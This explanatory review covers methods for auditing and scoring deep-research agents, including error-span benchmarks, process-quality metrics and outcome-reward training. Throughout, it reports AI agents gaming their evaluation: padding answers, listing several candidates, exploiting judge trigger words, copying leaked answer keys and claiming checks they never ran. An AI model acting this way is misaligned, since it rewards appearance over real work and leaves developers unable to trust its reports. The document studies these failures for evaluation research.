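**Dependency tracing.** Specialist prompts first re-examine the doubtful claims, mainly to remove false alarms. In the last step, the model marks a span as an error only if the agent commits to an unsupported or conflicting claim there, reuses it, or puts it in the final answer, so weak support alone isn't enough. The *Marta* claim drops out because nothing depended on it. Spans 4 and 5 depend on the claim about Harsund in span 3, so DRIFT should mark all three.

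This procedure does not require the auditor to know that Harsund is the right answer. It would mark the same spans if the answer were one of the other three yards.

### How well auditors find the errors

To compare auditors, the team built TELBench from 1,000 of the 1,890 trajectories with errors, classing 600 as easy and 400 as hard. A trajectory has about 12 spans on average.

The main score is F1, which the team calculates for each trajectory and then averages. *First-error accuracy* is stricter because it counts only trajectories in which the auditor's earliest marked span is the earliest real error. An auditor that marked only span 5 of the shipyard run would get an F1 of 50% but fail on first-error accuracy, because the first error is in span 3.

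| Auditing model | F1, direct prompt | F1, DRIFT | First error found, direct prompt | First error found, DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 22.5% | 50.5% | 10.3% | 23.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.9% | 52.5% | 14.9% | 20.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.9% | 54.9% | 11.3% | 24.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.0% | 48.4% | 15.7% | 19.9% |

DRIFT improved every model's F1 by at least 17 points, mostly because of the claim ledger. It used 1.6 to 4.7 times as many tokens as the direct prompt. Running the same models inside the coding agents Codex and Claude Code gave F1 scores of only 12% to 38%, so extra scaffolding alone doesn't explain the gain.

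Even so, DRIFT missed the first error in at least three-quarters of the trajectories. On the hard ones, it found the first error only 7% to 12% of the time. Picking one span at random from a 12-span trajectory would find it about 8% of the time.

The first error is often easy to miss. One question asked about a snooker match and gave the year the losing player turned professional as a clue. The agent settled on the 2021 UK Championship final in its first span without checking the other clues. Six spans later, it used the year the winner turned professional to satisfy the clue about the loser. Most auditors that used simpler methods marked the later span, where the contradiction is obvious, and missed the early choice that led to it. A developer who fixed only the mix-up between winner and loser would still have an agent that settles on a match before checking all the clues.

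On the Siege of Leningrad run, many auditors using the direct prompt reported no errors. The team suggests that the correct final answer influenced them. But the auditors hadn't seen the reference answer, so the agent's repeated claims that it had verified everything may be a better explanation.

DRIFT's advantage may be partly due to differences in the prompts. The direct prompt tells the model to prefer a small number of error spans and to return an empty list if it finds none, but every TELBench trajectory contains an error, so an empty list is always wrong. DRIFT's support check tells the model to flag liberally. The team points out that DRIFT's precision also rose, which suggests that it wasn't just marking more spans. But if an empty list counts as zero precision, merely returning fewer empty lists would also raise average precision.

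Newer models also do poorly at this task. Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 33 TELBench trajectories. On a single pass, GPT-5.5 found the first error in six of them and Opus 4.8 in three. They then prompted each model three more times to challenge its earlier answer and open any spans it hadn't read, which raised the totals to eight and five. A gain of two trajectories per model could easily be chance, but the same method also improved results on larger sets of long logs.

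### The missing test on clean runs

An auditor that flags every run will catch every faulty one, so a useful test also needs runs without errors. TELBench includes none, although the team had about 900. Its scores therefore don't show how often DRIFT would flag an error-free run. This matters most for runs with right answers, 63% of which had no labelled error.

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, shows how misleading detection rates can be without clean runs. The experiment used a simulated customer-support desk. A program produced 100 correct runs, then made faulty copies by changing one step at a time, for instance by issuing a refund without checking eligibility. Mohammadi compares how often a judge model flags the two versions:

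paired discrimination = (share of faulty runs flagged) − (share of their clean originals flagged)

A judge based on an eight-billion-parameter model flagged 99% of the faulty runs but also all 100 clean ones, so its paired discrimination was about zero. A larger model that saw only the customer's request and the agent's final reply was tested on four types of fault and flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the type. It couldn't have detected these faults, because none of them changed the reply, and it flagged the clean originals just as often.

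When the larger model was given every step and told to check each one, it detected all 200 of these faults and flagged none of the clean runs. The runs were short and followed a written procedure, so the result supports auditing the steps in principle but is only weak evidence that it would work on a 12-span web search.

### How reliable are the labels?

Whether a statement is a tentative guess or a commitment can depend on its wording. In span 3 of the shipyard run, the agent decided that the answer was Harsund. If it had written "Harsund looks likely, so I'll check it first", the span would probably not be an error, even if the agent then ran the same search. An agent that writes down little of its reasoning may also leave fewer visible errors without being more careful.

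The experts started from errors that language models had proposed, which may have influenced what they noticed. They could also see the reference answer. An expert who knows that Harsund is right may be more forgiving of an agent that guessed it, which would make 36.9% too low. But the models were told to propose every possible error, which may have pushed the figure up. The paper doesn't report how often the two experts agreed before settling their differences.

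A similar project, *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), gives some idea of how much agreement to expect. People labelled 8,509 agent steps as correct, neutral or incorrect, also with suggestions from models. Two annotators agreed on 89.1% of the steps, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.77. A separate group relabelled 100 trajectories without the suggestions and matched the original labels on 84.1% of the steps. The suggestions therefore didn't determine most of the labels, though they may account for some of the five-point difference. Agreement on the exact step where a run first goes wrong could well be lower.

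Fan and colleagues also report much higher first-error accuracy, up to 65.2% on GAIA. Their runs were shorter, averaging four to eight steps, and some had no errors. An auditor got credit for correctly reporting no error in those runs. The two sets of scores therefore can't show which auditor is better.

TELBench also excludes 890 of the trajectories with errors, keeping only those in which the error was verifiable from the trajectory, the span boundaries were stable and there was enough normal behaviour to make the search difficult. This makes the scores more trustworthy, since an auditor is less likely to be marked wrong because of a doubtful label. But developers can't leave out unclear cases, so auditors may do worse on ordinary runs. The exclusions don't affect the 36.9% figure, which comes from the full set of 2,790.

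### Telling luck from knowledge

An auditor can see that a claim lacks support, but can't tell from a single run what the agent would have answered if the truth had been different. Bronder (2026) designed tasks to test this in *Why Didn't It Check?*. In each task, a model gets a table of five candidates and must name the only one that qualifies or reply that the answer isn't established. One value that could affect the answer is missing. The prompt explains that a missing value is unknown, not false, and offers a tool call that would reveal it.

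In one task, a candidate needed a "yes" in three fields. Lucas had all three, while Emma had two and her third value was missing. The model, Qwen3-32B, noted that both would qualify if Emma's missing value was "yes". It then excluded her because it couldn't confirm the value, and answered "Lucas" without calling the tool.

Every task has two hidden versions, or *worlds*, behind the same visible table. In one world, Emma's missing value is "no", so the right answer is Lucas. In the other, it is "yes", and the right answer is that nothing is established. The model can't tell the worlds apart without the tool, so if it answers "Lucas" in both on the same evidence, it is right in one and wrong in the other.

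Bronder ran 64 such cases. The model got the missing value in 41 of them and answered "not established" in two. In the other 21, it gave a definite answer without the evidence. Ten of those answers were wrong and 11 were right by accident. It was right in 84% of cases (54 of 64), but only 67% of its answers (43 of 64) had adequate support.

A separate program then tried to repair the unsupported answers. It put each possible value into the empty field in turn and worked out the correct answer. If the correct answer depended on the value and the model had named a candidate anyway, the program called the tool and gave the model the result.

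This rule depends on whether the answer is supported, not on whether it is correct. The visible evidence is the same in both worlds, so a rule that acted only on wrong answers would require knowing the hidden value in advance, which nobody does in real use. It would also miss the 11 answers that were right by luck, which had no more support than the 10 wrong ones. When given the missing evidence, the model corrected all 10 wrong answers and kept all 11 right ones, which were now supported.

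The improvement might have come from getting a second chance to answer. To test this, Bronder collected 33 more unsupported answers from 512 new responses and continued each from the same saved state in three ways. The model withdrew all 33 answers when given evidence against them and kept all 33 when given evidence for them. A tool response with no information changed none of the answers, so another turn by itself didn't help.

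The experiment is small and artificial. A second model, Gemma 4, did not show the failure. It called the tool in all 512 of its responses and never gave an unsupported answer. The repair rule works only because each table has one missing field with a few possible values, whereas nobody can list every fact that might be missing from a web search.

An auditor can still check a web run the same way, by asking whether the pages the agent read would have looked any different if another answer were correct. In the five-span shipyard run, they wouldn't. The agent never learned who designed the bridge, so it would have answered "Harsund" even if the designer had trained at one of the other three yards. If all four yards were equally likely, that answer would be right one time in four.

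*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) applied a related test to agents that do scientific work. It reran each task twice, once with the key evidence withdrawn and once with it reversed. A right answer counted as grounded only if the agent reacted to the withdrawal and followed the reversal. By this standard, the Claude agents' score fell from 95% to 41%. Across all the agents tested, roughly a fifth of right answers were consistent with recall, and about as many with elimination. Ruling out the alternatives can be sound reasoning, so the stricter score probably understates how often the agents had good grounds for their answers.

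## Can the research process be given a score of its own?

An audit such as DRIFT, from *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, returns a list of faulty spans. This helps a developer repair an agent but is awkward for comparing agents, so several teams have tried to express process quality as a number. TRACE (February 2026) uses formulas that compare a run with a reference answer. MiroEval (March 2026) uses a judge model to rate the research without a reference answer.

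### How TRACE calculates a score

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, a different team from the makers of BrowseComp-Plus and *Bathys*, define the *utility* of a run as

U = A × √(E × C)

A is the outcome label, E is efficiency and C is "cognitive quality". The team chose to give E and C equal weight by using a square root. Because the formula multiplies them, a very low value for either one greatly lowers the whole score.

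Cognitive quality is the average of two further scores, evidence grounding and recovery from misleading pages. To measure grounding, the team splits the final answer into separate claims. A language model trained to compare texts then estimates the probability pᵢ that the cited evidence supports claim i. The grounding score is the geometric mean of these probabilities:

G = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

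Suppose an answer to the shipyard question claims that Harsund repaired the *Solveig* (0.95), that it trained apprentices (0.90) and that it trained the bridge's designer (0.05). The product of these scores is 0.04275, and its cube root is 0.35. An ordinary average would be 0.63, which is fairly high even though the crucial claim has almost no support.

The penalty weakens as the answer gets longer. With nine claims at 0.95 and one at 0.05, G is 0.71, so an agent can improve its score by padding the answer with facts that are easy to support. Averaging grounding with recovery weakens the penalty further. If the agent in the example has a recovery score of 0.90 and an efficiency of 0.85, its utility is 0.73 with the geometric mean and 0.81 with the ordinary one. A correct answer with no support would still get 0.62.

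Efficiency compares the number of actions T with their total cost:

E = (1 + 0.05 ln T) / (1 + ln(total cost))

If every action had a cost of 1, a run of ten actions would score 0.34 and a run of thirty would score 0.27. The agents' reported averages lie between 0.68 and 0.90, so typical actions must have had costs much lower than 1, but the paper doesn't list them. The formula also lowers an agent's score for extra searches that confirm its answer, even though these are part of good research.

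### Useful pages that earn nothing

TRACE penalizes unproductive actions more heavily, and it identifies them by *information gain*. A program converts each page and the reference answer into vectors and measures how similar they are. A page's gain is the amount by which its similarity exceeds the highest so far, or zero if it doesn't. The example below uses invented similarities and starts from zero.

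| Page | Similarity to "Harsund" | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| The brass band | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Olsen | 0.08 | 0 |
| The *Solveig* | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| The bridge | 0.06 | 0 |
| Brandt | 0.30 | 0 |

The Olsen page gets no credit, although the agent needs it to find the ferry. The Brandt page rules out the other three yards, but it also gets no credit because the *Solveig* page was already closer to the answer. When two pages in a row bring no gain, TRACE increases the penalty for the second by up to 50%, depending on how similar the two pages are. The page that settles the question therefore gets a larger penalty. Evidence recall, which counts labelled documents, would give credit for all five pages.

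Conversely, a leaked answer key can inflate process scores. Run D of the museum example found one quickly, so it would probably do well on efficiency, information gain and grounding.

The recovery measure uses planted "information traps", which are misleading but plausible pages. It counts the steps from a trap to the next page with positive gain and converts the average D into a score:

recovery = exp(−0.1 × D)

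An agent that recovers in one step scores 0.90, and one that takes five steps scores 0.61. But an agent that abandons a false lead and opens the bridge page hasn't recovered by this definition, because that page has no gain.

### Ranking agents that fail

Every wrong answer scores zero on utility, as it does on plain accuracy, so utility can't help a developer choose between two failed runs.

The *minimum-hint test* partly fills this gap. Each TRACE task comes with a known solution, and the test measures what share of it the agent must receive at the start to succeed in at least 90% of runs. If an agent needs the first two of the five shipyard searches, its minimum hint is 40%.

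AgentFounder-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1 each solved two of 50 hard tasks (4%) without help. AgentFounder needed an average hint of 22% and DeepSeek needed 35%, a useful difference that accuracy doesn't show. However, the hint always comes from one particular route, so an agent that would have started from the bridge may gain little from a hint about the band.

### How the rankings changed

Chen, Jiang and colleagues tested their score on 500 tasks they built themselves. The last column below, calculated from their averages for accuracy, efficiency and cognitive quality, shows the highest average utility their formula allows, assuming the efficiency and quality figures describe the correct runs.

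| Agent | Accuracy | Reported utility | Highest possible utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 78.2% | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 75.4% | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 65.8% | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| WebSailor-V2-30B | 62.5% | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| AgentFounder-30B | 60.1% | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| ReSum-GRPO | 58.8% | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| GLM-4.5 | 55.2% | 0.62 | 0.41 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 ranked first of the five open agents on accuracy but fourth on reported utility, mainly because of its low efficiency. AgentFounder rose from third on accuracy to first on utility. The team presents these changes in rank as evidence of a "high-score illusion" in plain accuracy.

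The reported utilities don't fit the formula, though. If wrong answers count as zero, an agent with 60.1% accuracy can't average 0.81. The mismatch is larger on BrowseComp, where AgentFounder had an accuracy of 31.5% and a reported utility of 0.73. The team may have averaged only over correct answers. In that case, the utilities largely don't reflect accuracy, and each agent's average covers a different set of questions. An agent that solves more hard questions will probably have longer runs and therefore lower average efficiency.

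In the last column, DeepSeek still drops to third among the open agents, but it is only about four points behind the leaders. The order also depends on the weights. Gemini is slightly ahead of OpenAI when efficiency and cognitive quality count equally, but OpenAI would be ahead if cognitive quality counted for 80%.

### How MiroEval rates the process

Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MiroEval*, score reports rather than short answers. They gave 100 tasks to 13 systems, including three versions of MiroThinker, which their own company makes. To score the process, a model first divides each log into steps and extracts the main findings. GPT-5.2 then rates five qualities:

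- how widely the system searched
- how deeply it analysed what it found
- whether it refined its conclusions as evidence came in
- how critically it treated its sources
- how well it avoided repetition and wasted searches

These ratings make up half of the process score. The other half depends on how well the log matches the report. The judge checks whether findings in the log appear in the report, whether the log supports the report's conclusions, and whether the system dealt with contradictions between sources.

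On the 70 text-only tasks, MiroThinker-H1 scored 87.0 out of 100 for including its findings in the report, but only 63.3 for conclusions supported by the log. Both were the highest scores of any system. Agents evidently put many conclusions in their reports that can't be traced to the log. They may have invented these conclusions, or reached them through reasoning they didn't record.

Unlike TRACE, this method can give a good score to research that ends without a definite answer. One task was to identify the main employers of graduates from China's elite universities. MiroThinker-H1 searched less widely than two other MiroThinker versions, but concluded that public data supported only a list of candidates, not a reliable top ten. Ye and colleagues rated its process highest of the three for efficiency and for agreement between log and report, although the same caution would have received no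 credit on a test with a reference answer.

Across systems, the process score had a correlation of 0.88 with report quality. This correlation is partly built in, because half of the process score comes from comparing the log with the same report. The published text-only figures give a correlation of about 0.86 for the whole process score and 0.78 for the five ratings alone. That is still strong, but it comes from comparing 13 systems with one another. To pick out bad runs, a developer needs to know whether a single agent's better-rated runs also produce better reports.

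The comparison with people also doesn't show that the process score is right, because they judged process and report together. Five volunteers ranked ten systems on five tasks, and Ye and colleagues report a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.91 with their own ranking, although the two rankings they print give 0.87. The volunteers agreed with the test that MiroThinker-H1 was best, which is some reassurance because the test's makers also built that system.

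When the team replaced the GPT judges with Gemini, process scores rose by 17 to 21 points. The overall ranking of the six systems compared stayed the same, but OpenAI Deep Research and MiroThinker-1.7 swapped places in the ranking by process score alone. A process score of 75 therefore means little without knowing which model was the judge.

Some of the five qualities would need changing for short questions. A report on electric cars benefits from many perspectives, but the shipyard question requires five particular facts. An agent that goes straight to the pages containing those facts has searched well, even though its search was narrow.

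### The case for scoring only the result

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that checking for a fixed sequence of tool calls is too rigid, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers didn't expect. It recommends usually grading what an agent produced rather than the path it took. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* also warns developers of coding agents against enforcing a rigid sequence on complex tasks.

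The shipyard question has at least one good route that its designer may not have considered. An agent could start with the bridge, find Brandt and the apprenticeship at Harsund, then look through the yard's repair records for a ferry whose cook founded a band. This route is as sound as the intended one, but a score based on similarity to known solutions could penalize it. *AgentLens* (2026), for example, evaluates coding agents partly by how close their runs are to known good ones.

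This objection is much weaker against checks on evidence, because the agent's answer needs a page that links the designer to Harsund whichever end the agent starts from. Anthropic itself recommends checking that retrieved sources support a research agent's claims, and reading transcripts to find out whether a failed run came from an agent error or a grading error.

A judge that rates the process may also reward an agent for appearing diligent. An agent can write a plan, say it is cross-checking its sources and declare every clue verified without having done the work. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, tested judges on customer-service runs with known outcomes. A judge passed 17.3% of the failed runs with a generic rubric and 11.5% with a rubric derived from examples of real successes and failures. However,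 the difference is only three runs, and the judge was a small model.

Judges may be less swayed by how impressive an agent's work looks when they answer narrower questions. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi et al., 2026) tested whether judges could tell if an agent's output met one specific requirement. The best judge scored 94.7% on deep-research reports, where 50% is chance, and people scored about the same. On coding trajectories, which averaged 49,400 tokens, the best judge scored 89.4%. Search trajectories can be just as long, so judges are likely to make more errors when they read the whole run than when they read only the report.

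### What a process score should predict

A test has *construct validity* if it measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies this idea from psychology to language models. One part of construct validity is *predictive validity*, or how well a score predicts later performance.

A process score should correlate with success, but a perfect match with the outcome label would make it redundant. In *ClawTrack*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report a correlation of 0.47 between process scores and success in more than 16,000 runs on office, travel and other everyday tasks. Their judge rates every turn separately from the result, so a failed run can still get a high score. By requiring a minimum process score as well as a good result, they rejected 21.2% of passes as lucky. However, a moderate correlation doesn't show that those passes were lucky, since a noisy score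 would also disagree with some outcomes.

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, propose a more demanding test. An evaluator already knows whether a run succeeded and what it cost. The process score is worth having if it improves the prediction of something the evaluator doesn't know yet:

added value = (accuracy of prediction from outcome, cost and process score) − (accuracy of prediction from outcome and cost)

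They tried this on 1,255 runs in which agents wrote software tests to catch a known bug. The visible outcome was whether the test ran and failed on the faulty program, as it should. The hidden outcome was whether it failed because of that particular bug, which they checked by applying the real fix and, separately, an unrelated change. Only 208 of the 722 tests that ran and failed met the hidden standard, so a process score had the potential to help a lot.

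The team measured prediction by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen good run ranks above a randomly chosen bad one. The gains in AUC from four judges with 4 to 14 billion parameters were not clearly different from zero. A 32-billion-parameter judge raised AUC by 0.050, but simple counts, such as how many files the agent read and how often it ran its own test, provided most of that gain without a judge. Once the prediction included those counts, the judge added only 0.020, with an uncertainty range that just reached zero.

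When the team told the same judge how the visible check had turned out, its AUC rose by 0.103. An evaluator who wants a separate measure of process should therefore hide the outcome from the judge. The agents were small and wrote code, so a stronger judge might add more on web research, but the method would still apply. For example, an evaluator could test whether adding process scores to ordinary accuracy and cost better predicts which agents stay accurate when someone plants a false page.

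Chen, Jiang and colleagues report a comparison of two agents that comes close to such a test. They call one agent robust, with a recovery score of 0.81, and the other brittle, with 0.65. On a harder set in which every task contained a trap, the robust agent's accuracy fell by 21.2 points and the brittle agent's by 20.7.

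## What does an agent learn when only correct answers are rewarded?

Process scores still play little part in training. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics for Deep Research*, most open deep-research agents learn from short questions with easily checked answers. The reward is usually the outcome label, so runs A, B and D of the museum example all receive the same reward.

### Learning from a reward

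In *reinforcement learning*, a model learns by trial and error from scored attempts. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every token it could write next. These probabilities make up its *policy*. In training, the model attempts a question and a program or judge model scores the attempt. An algorithm then adjusts the model to make the choices in well-scored attempts more likely and those in poorly scored attempts less likely. The model isn't shown examples of good searches, so it has to find them by trying.

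An *outcome reward* depends only on the final answer. Search-R1, an influential system from 2025, learns from this kind of reward. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, rebuilt it to find out which parts of the training mattered. The model, a version of Qwen2.5 with three or seven billion parameters, searches a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and gets three passages per query. It can search any number of times before answering. An answer receives a reward of 1 if it exactly matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise.

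A reward of 1 means little by itself, because the question may have been easy. *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, therefore compares several attempts at the same question. Each run i gets an *advantage*:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

A positive advantage raises the probability of what the model wrote in that run, and a negative one lowers it. The algorithm skips the text that tools returned, since the model didn't write it, and applies the same advantage to everything else, including every thought and query and the answer.

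### Eight runs at the museum question

Suppose the model attempts the museum question eight times. Four of the attempts are runs A to D, and the other four end in wrong answers. Three of the eight earn a reward, so the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625) = 0.484.

| Run | What happened | Reward | Advantage at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Confirmed all three clues and the year | 1 | +1.29 |
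| B | Remembered the year and checked one clue | 1 | +1.29 |
| D | Copied the year from a leaked list | 1 | +1.29 |
| C | Found the right page but misread the year | 0 | −0.77 |
| Four others | Gave wrong answers | 0 | −0.77 each |

Some programs use the sample standard deviation, as Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) do in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*. The advantages are then +1.21 and −0.72.

The algorithm reinforces run D's search for the question's wording as strongly as run A's checking. It reinforces a correct run more strongly when success is rare, so leaks and lucky guesses are reinforced most on the hardest questions. If run D had been the only success in the group, its advantage would have been +2.65.

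Run C has the opposite problem. Its search found the museum's own history page but gets the same −0.77 as the misreading that followed. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this mismatch in *STAMP*, using questions for which they had a list of the facts an agent needed. They traced each useful cited page back to the step that first found it. In runs with a wrong answer, 7.0% of steps were the first to find such a page but were penalized anyway, while in runs with a right answer, 83.5% of steps were rewarded without being the first to find one. That 83.5% includes some useful steps, such as opening a page that an earlier search had listed or running a search that rules out a rival candidate.

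If all eight runs fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. As Huang and colleagues point out, this happens even when one run has found part of the evidence and another has found nothing. The model also learns nothing from a group in which every run succeeds. If each run succeeds with probability q, the chance of eight identical results is

q⁸ + (1 − q)⁸

The chance that all eight answers in a group get the same reward is below 1% for a question that the model gets right half the time, but 66% for one that it gets right 5% of the time. DAPO, a variant of GRPO that Lin and colleagues describe, discards such groups and samples others. This takes extra runs, but the model can then learn from every group in the update. It still learns nothing from questions that it always fails.

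### Do agents really learn shortcuts?

In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) studied how outcome rewards changed an agent's research. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model to imitate good search runs, then trained it with an outcome reward on 2,234 generated questions. They compared the model before and after this second stage on BrowseComp questions that all their agents could answer, with each question broken down into about ten facts. After the outcome training, the agent cited slightly fewer pages per question (3.5, down from 3.8), and its citations supported fewer of the facts (5.3, down from 6.2). In the runs they read, the agent tended to settle on an answer from the last few links in the question without checking the other conditions, much as in run B.

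The outcome reward's effect on accuracy depended on the agent's context limit. At 64,000 tokens, the limit used in training, the reward raised accuracy by an average of 6.4 points across four tests. At 128,000 tokens, it lowered accuracy by an average of about half a point. The researchers attribute this to shortcuts, but the training limit may also have contributed, because runs that exceeded it received no reward, which gave the agent an incentive to stop early. The limit can't be the whole explanation, since an agent trained under the same limit with an added reward for evidence did improve at 128,000 tokens.

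Habits that don't help at all can spread in the same way. In the Search-R1 experiments, one model wrote more and more blocks of explicit reasoning until its accuracy collapsed. Just before the collapse, the number of blocks correlated at 0.43 with the reward, compared with about −0.05 in a stable training run. Xu, Lu and colleagues suspect that the blocks got credit because they happened to appear in successful attempts. When they dropped the instruction to reason before each action, the seven-billion-parameter model's average accuracy rose from 40.3% to 42.2%.

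### When marking errors are random

Judge models also make errors, and so do reference answers. As in the formula for observed accuracy, let *a* be the share of right answers that the marker accepts and *b* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If the errors are random, right answers receive an average reward of *a* and wrong answers an average of *b*. The difference is *a* − *b* instead of 1, and subtracting the group mean removes the constant *b*. The expected update, or *policy gradient*, keeps its direction but is multiplied by *a* − *b*. With *a* = 0.97 and *b* = 0.04, it is 93% of its full size.

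In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out that this factor is exact only if the algorithm subtracts the mean without also dividing by the standard deviation. The division matters most on hard questions. If only 5% of attempts are right, the judge accepts 4.85% of all attempts correctly and 3.8% by mistake, so 44% of the rewarded runs have wrong answers. The mistaken rewards also increase the standard deviation, which in a large group reduces the update to about 72% of its full size.

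Even so, the model should improve. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show mathematically that right answers eventually take over if a is greater than b, and wrong answers take over if b is greater. If the two are equal, training favors neither. As long as a is greater than b, their theory predicts that random errors only delay the result. They trained a small model to write Python programs, and it improved, stalled or got worse as the theory predicted.

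Real training runs end, so slower learning can mean lower final accuracy. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy in the Python experiment reached 20.8% with correct marks. With a − b = 0.3, it reached 16.0% when most errors were right answers marked wrong, and 14.6% when most were wrong answers marked right. Noise also affects some models more than others. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues that the survey covers, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the marks reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without reversals. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, although the theory predicts only slower learning.

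A wrong reference answer is a less random error because it affects all eight runs at once. If the museum question's reference answer were 1971, only run C of the four would earn a reward, and the algorithm would reinforce run C's misreading.

### When the agent can exploit the marker

Errors that favour a particular style of answer are more dangerous, because the agent can learn the style. Suppose a judge accepts "Harsund, or possibly one of the three other yards". An agent can then list all four yards as soon as it has found the *Solveig* page, without finding out who designed the bridge. The list earns a reward every time, so training makes the agent produce it more often, and the judge makes more errors.

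In their survey, Gupta and Joshi describe an arithmetic experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which the marker wrongly accepted any response containing the word "python". The model ended with 0.6% of its answers correct, compared with 85.6% under accurate marking. It didn't exploit a similar trigger that worked only half the time. Judge models have similar weaknesses. In another experiment in the survey, the judge tended to accept generic opening phrases, and after training, 94% of the model's outputs were "Thought Process:".

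Search agents have exploited simpler scoring methods. *MaskSearch* (2025) rewarded an agent for the share of the reference answer's words that appeared in its answer, and the agent padded its answers with irrelevant text. When the researchers added a length penalty, the agent instead listed candidate answers within the length limit.

The results for other rules are less consistent. *R1-Searcher* (2025) also got long, padded answers when the reference answer only had to appear somewhere in the response, but shorter ones when the response had to match it exactly. *ZeroSearch* (2025) reports overlong answers even with exact matching. Extra words should make an exact match fail, so its grader may have accepted looser matches.

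In *MaskSearch*, using a judge model to reward answers led to scores 34.7 points higher than the word-based reward and 19.5 points higher than the version with a length penalty. However, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model judged answers in both training and evaluation, so an agent that had learned to exploit that judge would also have scored well. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that weaker judges may accept long, incorrect responses. Its grading instructions include an example of a hedged answer that the judge should mark as incorrect.

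A bonus can hinder an agent from learning to answer correctly even when the judge is accurate. *QuarkMedSearch* (2026) added a small reward for using the right format when training a medical search agent. The format score rose steadily, while correctness fluctuated without a clear trend. Correctness began to improve once the paper limited the bonus to right answers.

### Guessing and staying silent

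*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) studies shortcuts on science questions. It conjectures that training on final answers alone teaches models to guess and check, because doing so is always better than giving up.

In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) found that seven-billion-parameter search agents rewarded only for correct answers declined to answer just 1.2% to 1.7% of questions, although 44% to 50% of the answers they gave were wrong.

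The team tried an obvious remedy, a small reward of 0.05 for declining, but a model trained from scratch with it declined 99.9% of the questions. Under this reward, an agent should still answer whenever it has more than a 5% chance of being right. A model that can't yet search well probably gets more reward at first by declining, and once it always declines, it can't learn how often it would have been right.

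A fixed reward for declining to answer worked better on a model that had first imitated 5,000 search runs by a stronger model. When declining earned 0.2, the share of its answers that were right rose from 55.9% to 64.9%, but its accuracy across all questions fell from 55.2% to 48.8%. The team got a better trade-off by setting the reward for each question according to how often an earlier version of the model had answered it correctly. With that change, 66.2% of the model's answers were right, and its accuracy across all questions was 52.9%.

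Agents can also stop answering even when they aren't rewarded for it. When Xu, Lu and colleagues gave partial credit for answers that shared words with the reference answer, training became unstable, and the score collapsed when the agent stopped answering. They attribute this to missing and wrong answers both earning zero. That can't be the whole explanation, because only an answer can earn a reward. Still, penalties of 0.1 for not answering and 0.1 for not searching prevented the collapse and raised average accuracy from 39.1% to 42.9%.

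### The case for outcome rewards

Outcome rewards have nevertheless produced capable agents. Developers need only questions and answers, not people to grade every search, and an answer that is a name or a year leaves little room for dispute. The agent can also find strategies that nobody planned, such as starting the shipyard question from the bridge.

*MaskSearch* compared three versions of Qwen2.5-7B on six sets of questions, measuring the share of the reference answer's words that appeared in each response. The model averaged 58.3% with instructions alone, 67.3% after imitating 58,000 successful search runs, and 67.7% after training with Search-R1's method, which rewards only correct answers and uses no example runs. The comparison is approximate because the measure can favour padded answers.

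The runs in Xu, Lu and colleagues' experiments were short, with agents averaging between 1.35 and 1.97 searches per question, depending on the training algorithm. If one of two searches was useful, rewarding the whole run gives undue credit to only one other search. Crediting the right search is much harder in a run with thirty.

Luck should also average out over many questions. An agent that picks one of the four shipyards at random gets a large advantage when it is right, but it is wrong three times out of four. An agent that finds the evidence is right far more often, so the rewards favour searching overall. The figures in *STAMP* fit this argument. Runs that found none of the target evidence were right 18.0% of the time, compared with 69.1% for runs that confirmed at least one of the required relations.

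Averaging over many questions doesn't help if a shortcut works reliably. Suppose careful runs are always right when they finish, but one in five exceeds the context limit and gets no reward. Runs that stop at the first plausible candidate are right 85% of the time. The average reward is then 0.80 for careful runs and 0.85 for hasty ones, so training reinforces stopping early. More questions of the same kind will strengthen the habit. Leaked answers and questions with a single decisive clue have the same effect. Varied questions help only if the shortcut fails on enough of them.

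### DR Tulu 2 and generated questions

Training on varied questions requires many of them, and developers increasingly have agents write them. *DR Tulu 2*, by Chen, Faria and colleagues, describes a 2026 system from the Allen Institute for AI and three universities. An agent starts with a collection of documents and as few as 100 seeds, such as names or users' questions. It explores the collection from each seed, gathers information that the agent being trained won't be given, and writes a question and a *verifier* for scoring attempts at it. The system also predicts which searches the agent being trained is likely to make, downloads matching web pages once, and adds them to a local search index.

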